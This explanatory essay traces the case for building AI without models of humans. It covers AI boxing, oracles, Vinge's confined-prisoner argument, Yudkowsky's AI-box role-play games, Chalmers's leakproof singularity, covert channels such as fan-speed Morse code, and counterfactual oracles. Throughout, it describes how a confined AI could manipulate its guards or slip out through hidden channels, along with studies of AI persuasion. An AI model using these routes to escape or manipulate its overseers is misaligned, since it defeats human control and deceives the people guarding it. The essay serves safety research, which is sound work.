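# How the case for AI without models of humans developed

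## What does it mean to build an AI without models of humans?

Proponents of AI without human models argue that a very capable AI would be safer if it knew little or nothing about human minds. They imagine an AI that designs materials or proves theorems without ever learning what people like or how they make mistakes. The argument belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most research in that field instead tries to teach AI what people want.

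The argument concerns systems far more general than a chess program or a spam filter. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. People who check a superintelligence's output are checking work they could not have done themselves, so what the system has learned about them matters a good deal.

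Much of the worry is about manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives the listener facts and reasons and works only if they survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgments, often without their noticing. On either definition, a manipulator benefits from knowledge about people, specifically about where their judgment is weak.

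Present-day systems already have some of this ability. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards, then rated the belief again and decided whether to commit money. The model had a hidden goal in every chat. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques in some chats and not to deceive in others. The model shifted beliefs and behavior, but the researchers counted any shift, whatever caused it, so honest argument may account for part of the effect. Chats with more manipulative techniques were also not consistently more successful.

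### What counts as a human model

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published the most direct statement of the case, *Thoughts on Human Models*, in 2019. Kumar worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In its *February 2019 newsletter*, MIRI presented the essay as a call to prioritize approaches that work well "in the absence of human models".

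For Kumar and Garrabrant, a human model is any part of an AI system that represents or imitates human preferences, judgment, thought or behavior. Their definition grows out of a practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Safety researchers therefore usually have the machine learn them from evidence, such as what people say they prefer, how they behave and what they approve of. Whatever model the machine forms from this evidence is a human model, and so is a model of the mental processes that produce the evidence. The definition also includes systems that imitate human thought or behavior for purposes other than capturing preferences.

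The definition covers quite different things. A system that infers from ticket sales that commuters would rather walk farther than change trains has learned a preference. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that reads a description of an outcome and predicts whether people would approve of it. A system that reproduces an expert's steps in breaking down a problem imitates human thought, even if nobody asked it what the expert wants.

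Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish human models from people's "actual preferences", meaning what people would want on reflection. They class human models among the procedures for estimating those preferences. Someone who approves a plan has limited time and information, so a perfect predictor of that person's approval would reproduce their errors as well as their good sense.

### Models by design and models by accident

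A human model is *explicit* when designers include it on purpose. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI system, one network learns to predict which answer they will choose, and a second network is trained to give answers that the first scores highly. The first network is an identifiable predictor of approval. *Thoughts on Human Models* finds human modeling in the basic setup of most of the leading safety proposals of the time, including debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), published in the same month as Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, gives a straightforward reason for building systems this way: training AI to do what people want requires studying people, including their biases.

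An *implicit* human model is one that a system learns from its task or data without anyone designing it, because information about people helps the system succeed. Even very abstract tasks can contain such information. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that puzzles carry traces of the people who composed them. A student who suspects an arithmetic slip because the answer is not a round number is assuming that examiners prefer round answers, and a puzzle-solving program could learn to make the same assumption.

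Designers can leave out an explicit model of humans by choosing another training method. An implicit model is harder to exclude because it may not be a separate component that they can remove, so they have to control what the system learns from. Systems can also model humans to different degrees, as the following four examples show.

Go is the clearest example. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the game, began by training on thousands of human games. Its network learned to predict the moves of strong players, so it contained a model of humans, but only of how they play Go. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a successor that skipped this stage and learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the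 game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) is the accompanying scientific paper.

How the training works makes it plain why no human model is needed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the procedure for AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and returns an improved list of probabilities, **π**. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules then supply the real result, *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce the quantity

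*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the game's result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those found by the search, and the last, weighted by a constant *c*, keeps the parameters small. Every target in the formula comes from the rules or from the program's own search. The first stage of the original AlphaGo instead used moves that people had played as targets.

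Humanlike output is weak evidence that a system contains a model of humans. Silver and colleagues examined the twelve openings most popular among human players in an online database and found that AlphaZero had discovered every one by itself and played it often during training. AlphaZero found these openings because they are good chess, although a spectator could easily have concluded that it had studied the masters.

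A protein-structure predictor is a slightly less pure case. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence, together with related sequences, and outputs the 3D position of each heavy atom. Training compares these positions with structures that laboratories determined experimentally. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

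AlphaFold depends far more on human work than AlphaGo Zero does. Its training data come from years of laboratory work, and Jumper and colleagues built physical and biological knowledge about proteins into its design. This knowledge came from people but is about proteins, whereas the case against human models concerns knowledge about people. The positions of a protein's atoms don't depend on what the experimenter believes. The choice of which proteins to study probably reveals a little about human interests, though it is hard to see how a machine could use that.

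Neither system is close to AGI. The engineers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. The two programs show that a machine can surpass people or rival laboratory experiments at a hard, well-defined task without modeling humans, but they don't show whether a machine could reach general ability that way.

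Kumar and Garrabrant's own example, an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city, is less clear-cut. Designing tunnels and timetables is engineering, but the system is for passengers, so a planner has to consider when they travel and how long they are willing to wait. The AGI's designers might include no component for predicting human approval, and it could still learn a fair amount about human behavior because the task requires it.

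A chatbot that learns from human text is at the far end. It is first trained to predict the next word in what people have written, and some grasp of what annoyed customers want helps it predict how a letter of complaint continues. The model of humans it develops this way is rich but implicit, and developers commonly add an explicit one afterwards by training on people's ratings of its answers. Kumar and Garrabrant judged that an AI trained in a computer-generated environment was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

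### Four things a designer can restrict

Limiting what a machine knows about people is one of several ways to limit the machine, and it was proposed fairly late. The designers of the transit planner, for example, could restrict its *channels* to the outside world by running it on an isolated computer with invented city data, which writers on AI call boxing. They could restrict the *form of its output* so that it only answers questions, which would make it an oracle. They could restrict the *scope of its goals* by ordering it to produce one design within a fixed budget and then stop. An AGI that carries out limited orders and pursues no open-ended aims of its own is called a task AGI. Or the designers could restrict its *knowledge* so that it learns no more about passengers and officials than the job requires.

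A designer can use these restrictions together or separately. An isolated machine may have been trained on psychology textbooks, while one with internet access may have been trained only on geometry. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists boxing, some kinds of oracle and some tools with clear formal specifications among existing work that does not rely on human models. That description applies to the safety method, since boxing works the same way whatever the system inside knows and does not prevent it from knowing a great deal about the people guarding it.

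Over some thirty years, attention moved from AI systems' channels, output and goals toward their knowledge, though with plenty of overlap. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, discussed confining advanced AI systems in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also discussed confinement in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, began running tests in which he played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human guard into releasing him.

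*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined oracles at length. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed them alongside "genies", his word for machines that carry out one command and then wait for the next. In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky wrote about task AGI on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, and extended the restriction to what an AI knows. He described a *behaviorist genie*, a task AGI whose designers keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows.

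Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as many bounded services instead of one general agent. Kumar and Garrabrant's essay followed within weeks. Its central theme was AI without human models, which they argued would be easier to check and less dangerous if something went wrong. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes STEM AI, a system that works only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The last main text is a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021).

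All these proposals have a competitiveness cost, which is the loss in performance or ease of building that a safety restriction causes, compared with unrestricted rivals. If the loss is large, developers who accept the restriction may fall behind those who do not, and the safer design may go unused.

| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler, *Engines of Creation* | Confinement of advanced AI |
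| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Superhuman machines and their confinement |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments | Role-played tests of confinement |
| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking Inside the Box* | Oracles |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Boxing, oracles and genies |
| mid-2010s | Yudkowsky's articles on Arbital | Task AGI and the behaviorist genie |
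| January 2019 | Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* | AI services |
| February 2019 | Kumar and Garrabrant, *Thoughts on Human Models* | AGI without human models |
| May 2020 | Hubinger, *An overview of 11 proposals* | STEM AI, among other designs |
| August 2021 | Bensinger | Transcript of Garrabrant and Shah's conversation |

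## Why did early writers think a confined AI could talk its way out?

Drexler wanted to get useful work out of superhuman machines without having to trust them. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) summarizes Drexler's plan from *Engines of Creation* (1986), which was to surround such a machine with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

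The same book had a similar plan for nanotechnology, building things at the scale of molecules. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes this *sealed assembler lab* in a chapter on accidents and abuse. The devices are about a thousandth of a millimeter across, so a wall one centimeter thick is to them what a wall kilometers thick would be to a person. A spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate a device. Researchers could therefore build whatever they liked inside the lab.

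Vinge traced the idea of a useful superhuman machine to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Drexler intended his walls to work whether or not the machine was docile. But an AI is useful only if people outside the walls read what it produces and act on it.

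### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge thought confining an AI was "intrinsically impractical." He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year of thought inside the house takes about 32 seconds outside. When the masters spend five minutes considering a message, the prisoner has more than nine years to prepare the next one. If they wait eight hours before replying, the prisoner has about nine centuries.

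The argument has three steps. The masters keep the prisoner because they want something from him, so they have to let some of his advice out of the house. He has vastly more time to devise that advice than they have to check it. Eventually, he finds advice that they will follow and that also frees him.

The last step assumes that the prisoner knows what his masters would count as helpful and what they would fail to notice. Vinge's prisoner knows this already because Vinge tells the reader to imagine "yourself" in the house, and the reader has spent a lifetime among people. A machine that had never met a person would have to work it out from whatever came through the channel. Thinking faster would give it years to study each sentence but would not make the masters write more often. Perhaps a superintelligence could infer a great deal from so little text, but Vinge doesn't explain how.

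Vinge saw that speed has limits. He clearly doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. He used the dog to separate "weak superhumanity," a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity," a different kind of mind that he found hard to describe. His prisoner, a person with more time, is an example of the weak kind.

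The helpful advice might be a technical design with a hidden function, such as a cooling system for the machine's own computer that doubles as a radio transmitter, or it might be an argument that convinces the keepers that they should open the door. The design would require a lot of physics and a rough idea of what the inspectors check, while the argument would require knowledge of the keepers themselves. Vinge's word "incidentally" fits the technical design better, but the best-known tests of his conclusion relied on argument.

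Vinge rejected Drexler's other safeguard, building rules into the machine's mind, because he expected that any rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

### The AI-box experiments

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) turned the dispute into a game. He announced the first two rounds on a mailing list, beginning with a conversation he expected its members to recognize. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers. Another answers that a "transhuman" AI (one beyond human ability) would simply convince them to let it out. The first person insists he could always say no, and the second offers him $10 if he manages to refuse.

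One player plays the AI, and the other, the *gatekeeper*, guards it. They talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he likes. If he has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him.

Under the protocol that Yudkowsky published after the second round, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting him to accept a blueprint for a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore excludes the hidden transmitter and tests only persuasion. The AI player may lie and promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer real money or make real threats.

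Gatekeepers may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may even drop out of character, as long as they keep talking. But they may not consult friends, and if they ask for a week to think it over, they can be told that the week has passed. A real guard would probably try these two defenses first. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI. Neither player may reveal afterwards what the other said unless both agree.

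Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with $10 at stake. David McFadzean followed in July, with $20 at stake. Both let Yudkowsky, playing the AI, out. Yudkowsky told the list that McFadzean held out for around four hours, and that two hours was only the minimum time a gatekeeper had to listen. The only rules the players had agreed on for these two rounds were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky says he followed the later protocol's rules for the AI player anyway, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

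By Yudkowsky's own account, people then began offering him much larger sums, in the thousands of dollars, if he could persuade them to release him. They seemed to him more curious than convinced that a superhuman AI could not sway them, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

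### What five games can show

The mailing list began arguing about the games within a day of the announcement, under the subject line *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. One member, Michael Wiik, called the protocol ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie even about agreeing to it. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and must announce the release himself, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. He meant the games only to show people that they were wrong about themselves when they said that they would leave an AI in its box until it convinced them it was friendly, and that nothing it said could convince them against their will.

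Five games are enough to suggest that gatekeepers of this sort give in far more than 1 percent of the time, unless something about the game made it easier to release the AI than it would be in life. If each gatekeeper had a 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about 1 in 100,000.

Hal Finney (2002) admired the result but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he wondered what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how strong the gatekeeper's reasons were. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time.

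Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who lost the third game, later gave Finney's doubt some support. He said that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he thought that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and one of the three played for large sums, which fits Shulman's view, but five games are too few to establish it. If the three wins had been distributed among the five games at random, they would have included both small-stakes games three times in ten.

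It's unclear whether real stakes would make a guard more or less likely to release the AI. A guard who thinks the machine might kill everyone has a much better reason to refuse than a player with only $20 at stake, but one who believes it can cure his dying child has a much better reason to give in.

When another member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, saying that readers would look at whatever had worked and say it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair point about hindsight, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a real AI could have used the same argument. Some readers later wondered whether he had simply told the gatekeepers that a reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. His rules forbid such appeals to the real world, and he has said that he used no clever trick, but only the players can check this.

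The gatekeepers also weren't representative of the people who might one day guard an AI, because Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That was the right choice for testing their claim, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often a trained guard would fail. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his protocol page.

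Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes playing one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and thought afterward that the rules needed changes. Another player lost as the AI to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Players choose whether to report their games, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these accounts.

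Anders Sandberg (2002), who ten years later co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, suggested adding a scenario to the game that gave a stronger motive for keeping the AI in, and replacing the lone gatekeeper with a committee. Yudkowsky's page also lists committees as a possible variant, but he left them for others to try. A laboratory that took the danger seriously would be unlikely to give one person sole power to open the box and then forbid him to ask a colleague. The five games show, at most, that a guard who has that power and can't consult anyone can fail.

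### The player who already knew people

Because Yudkowsky was only a human playing the part of the AI, Finney concluded that a superintelligence "should be far more able to convince people."

That conclusion follows only if the machine knows at least as much about people as Yudkowsky did. He shared a language and a culture with his gatekeepers, and he had argued about this subject with people who held their views. A machine could far surpass him at physics and still be worse at guessing what would persuade David McFadzean. The games tested a persuader who understood people well, so we can't infer from them how one without that understanding would have done.

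Colin Hales argued on the mailing list that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but added that some people would still argue for a larger box, such as a whole sealed laboratory, or for exposing the AI to the outside world during training and confining it afterwards. He thought these variations would not matter if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep an AI in. Hales (2002) replied the same day that he still had no reason to take the $20.

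Today's language models resemble the last of these variations, since they have learned a lot about people from human writing before anyone confines them.

### How persuasive current systems are

Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later.

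In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The chats in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic. The researchers tried to give the human persuaders, who were debaters and professional canvassers, every advantage. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had each had a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers.

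| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

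A fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Unlike gatekeepers, these people had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, and £1 is even less than Nathan Russell had at stake. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. That is less reassuring for confining an AI than it would be for an election, because a guard who is persuaded only briefly could still let the AI out.

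The AI's longer, faster replies may help explain why it won the second experiment. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

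This result supports Drexler's side of the argument fairly well. A narrow, slow channel removed the AI's advantage over experts, and a designer could make the channel narrower still. But the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the situation of Vinge's prisoner, because it delayed replies by 92 seconds rather than giving the machine years to compose them.

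The result counts against the view that a machine must read its listener closely in order to persuade. If persuasion depends mostly on the quantity of information, an AI that knew a lot about its subject but fairly little about its guard might still be convincing. But the experiment can't show how little knowledge of the guard would be enough, because all the AI systems had learned from human writing, and picking out facts that an undecided voter will take as reasons already requires some idea of how voters think.

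As far as the developers' public accounts show, the AI containment failures reported in 2026 resulted from weaknesses in software and its configuration, not from an AI persuading a guard. Yudkowsky's claim was always about what happens when the software does contain the AI. In his reply to Wiik, he said that an AI could influence the people around it even if it respected every digital and physical precaution.

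Later writers inferred that if the human keeper is the weak point, stronger confinement doesn't help much, and what the machine knows about people becomes part of the security problem. A machine that knows little about its keepers has less to use in persuading them, although it may learn something from the questions they ask.

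## Did the oracle proposals limit what the machine may know about people?

The oracle proposals mostly did not limit what the machine may know about people. The philosopher David Chalmers recommended keeping information about people away from a confined AI, but only while its makers were still testing it. Other writers doubted that a very capable machine would stay ignorant of people for long. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, later tried to design oracles that would be safe however much they knew about their users.

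### Stopping information from leaking in

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began with a fairly ordinary plan for confinement. Developers would create their first AI systems inside a simulated world, where the systems could act freely without affecting the real one, and would watch them to see whether they were benign. Chalmers called the ideal version a *leakproof singularity*. A singularity, in his sense, is a process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and it is leakproof if nothing gets out of the simulation while this happens.

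Chalmers then pointed out that such a simulation would be useless, because people have to observe it to learn anything, and whatever they observe affects them. They can also let the AI out, and an AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure if they gave it access to the world. He thought that even a silent superintelligence could get out if it had read human texts. It could easily use them to model much of human psychology, then behave inside its own world in whatever way would make the people watching release it.

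Vinge's prisoner had to send his masters advice to escape, but Chalmers's AI could escape without saying anything if it understood the people observing it. Cutting off conversation therefore doesn't help much unless developers also limit what the AI knows. "We must also prevent information from leaking in," Chalmers wrote. He wanted developers to avoid communicating directly with the AI and to give it no access to information about people.

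*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk Chalmers gave that year, lists "no external input" among his rules and explains that the simulated minds must not be able to tell how the people outside react to them. In the 2010 paper the rule became "minimize input," probably because Chalmers accepted that some information would get in anyway. People design the simulated world, and a clever inhabitant can draw conclusions from the design. Developers could remove quirks and other hints that anyone had designed it, but Chalmers expected a superintelligence to find hints they had missed. He called the leakproof singularity "an unattainable ideal" and thought his precautions were more likely to work on early systems than on superintelligence.

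In Chalmers's plan, the AI does no work for people while it is ignorant of them. If it seems safe and likely to be helpful, the developers allow limited communication and later connect it to the physical world, which ends its ignorance. Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, wanted an AI that could do useful work while knowing little about people.

Chalmers's other advice would put much knowledge about people into the machine. His first choice was AI based on human beings, such as an emulation of a human brain, which would be about as complete a human model as anyone could build. If that wasn't possible, he wanted AI with human-friendly values, such as valuing human survival and obeying human commands. But a machine can't value human survival without some idea of what a human is. A developer who follows this advice has to decide how much "minimize input" still rules out.

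He also thought that simulating an entire physical world would take enormous computing power, and that competition might push developers to ignore constraints that slowed them down.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Chalmers's problem but concentrated on what comes out of the box. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) reviewed existing forms of confinement and proposed a protocol that he hoped would delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. One of his concerns is covert channels, which are routes for information that the confinement's designers didn't anticipate. In *The AI containment problem*, he gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code.

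His protocol allows only "safe questions," which a person could eventually answer without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and she doesn't know which is better. She asks the AI which one to try first, and it answers with a single bit. If exactly one of the cures works, finding it by choosing at random takes four and a half years on average. A truthful answer reduces that to three years, and a false one raises it to six.

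Yampolskiy believed that this protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. Its security therefore doesn't depend on keeping the AI ignorant. However, the protocol gives up most of what a superintelligence could offer. It could also become harder to maintain if it works well, because a scientist who has received fifty excellent one-bit answers will probably want a longer one.

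*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) also discusses depriving an oracle of facts about the outside world as one of several methods of control. A related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but still not particularly safe. People can still fall for traps or social engineering (being manipulated into giving up access), or may come to depend on the oracle.

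In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word *stunting* for limits on an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. Developers might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict what it can read. He warned that an AI might make itself more intelligent if it were stunted too little, but would be just another dull program if it were stunted too much. Stunting covers information of every kind, so developers who wanted an AI to be superb at chemistry but ignorant of psychology would have to apply it selectively. Selective stunting is much closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant later argued for.

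### What a machine could work out from scraps

The main objection to withholding information is that an intelligent enough machine could reconstruct it from very little. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by present standards. One night the stars begin to change, about one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are timed to appear in perfect sequence only from Earth. People realize they are looking at a binary message and devote almost all of Earth's brainpower to decoding it.

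Yudkowsky claims that a civilization studying the pictures in the message bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. The senders turn out to be running the civilization's world on their own computer. Its people are therefore in the position of a boxed AI, and they learn enough about the senders to get out.

Yudkowsky is surely right that people use evidence inefficiently. Twenty yes-or-no facts can pick out one possibility from about a million if each rules out half of those remaining. A page of text contains thousands of bits, so a rule that gives the machine "only a little" information may still give it plenty.

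But physics is a favorable case for this argument. The law of falling bodies is short and applies to every falling object, so one good guess explains a great deal. Human psychology, by contrast, depends on the accidents of one species' evolution and on the cultures that followed. A machine might correctly infer that its makers breathe oxygen and see in color, and still be unable to tell whether flattery works on them. Better reasoning wouldn't help if creatures with very different minds fit the same evidence equally well.

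Bostrom added a caveat to stunting that is harder to answer. He thought a superior mind might learn a lot by examining itself, even without a library, because its source code reflects its designers' choices and it can study the physical characteristics of its circuits.

An oracle whose makers told it nothing about themselves could still learn something about human weaknesses by reading its own code, if that code included routines for compressing photographs and sound. Photo compression discards fine color detail because human eyes are bad at seeing it, and audio compression discards quiet sounds that people can't hear over louder ones. The oracle could also learn from error checks which mistakes its programmers expected to make, and from a shutdown routine that they thought they might want to turn it off.

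The oracle would learn more about people from the questions it was asked. Yampolskiy's question about two cures reveals that its makers get sick and want to avoid it, and that three years is a long time to them. A question about share prices reveals that they trade and disagree about what things are worth.

The oracle could not learn from any of this what to say to a particular guard. It would probably have to say something and see how the guard reacted, which a conversation allows. If users ask more follow-up questions after answers that mention children than after answers that mention money, the oracle has learned something about persuading them. This is a good reason for Chalmers's rule against letting the simulated minds observe people's reactions. An oracle's users could follow a version of the rule by erasing the machine's memory after every answer and writing each question without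 reference to earlier ones, but then they could no longer ask what an answer meant.

A machine's makers can probably keep it from knowing its guards well, at least if it is not far beyond human ability, but they can't keep it from knowing that it has guards and roughly what the guards want.

### Removing the reward for manipulation

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, did not try to limit what the machine knows. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it can affect the world only through its answers, and that at least one possible answer, which they call *e*, would eventually lead people to release it. They also assumed that release gives the oracle the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will then answer *e* to every question. Even if designers can't prevent the oracle from discovering *e*, they can withhold reward for that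 answer or make the oracle unable to give it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* is a way to make *e* worthless. Someone asks it for a number, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it answers. Usually it then shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterward. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* happens instead. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real profit figure and rewards the oracle for the accuracy of its answer.

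Let *F* be the true profit and *o* the oracle's answer, and let *I* be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring predictions that gives the best average score to someone who answers with the true average. A simple one is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)², which penalizes an answer by the square of its error. If erasures happen with probability *p*, and *m* and *V* are the average and the variance of the profit when nobody reads the answer, the oracle's expected reward is

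−*p* × [*V* + (*m* − *o*)²]

The oracle can't change *m* or *V*, because both describe cases in which nobody reads its answer. It can improve only the squared term, which is smallest when it answers *m*. The probability *p* multiplies the whole expression, so erasures can be rare without changing which answer is best. The oracle gains nothing by persuading its readers to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they read the answer.

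Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the counterfactual oracle on 26 imaginary companies whose profits respond to predictions. When people read a prediction, the company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle predicts 6. When people read this, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

An ordinary oracle, rewarded for matching what happens after people read its answer, would get more reward by saying 10.5. The company would then earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the prediction would be exactly right, but only because the oracle had raised the company's profit by three quarters. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a counterfactual oracle that said 10.5 would lose about 0.2 in expected reward and gain nothing.

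The oracle in the experiment was a small neural network that learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be when nobody read its predictions. When people did read them, the predictions stayed wrong, by 30 percent of the unread profit according to the formula. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates what a counterfactual oracle predicts but doesn't test whether the design would restrain a clever one.

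People who use such an oracle have to remember that it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This is useful for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, someone who asks about future risks hopes the predictions will turn out false because people acted on them. The oracle is less helpful to an investor who wants to know what a share will be worth after everyone has read the forecast.

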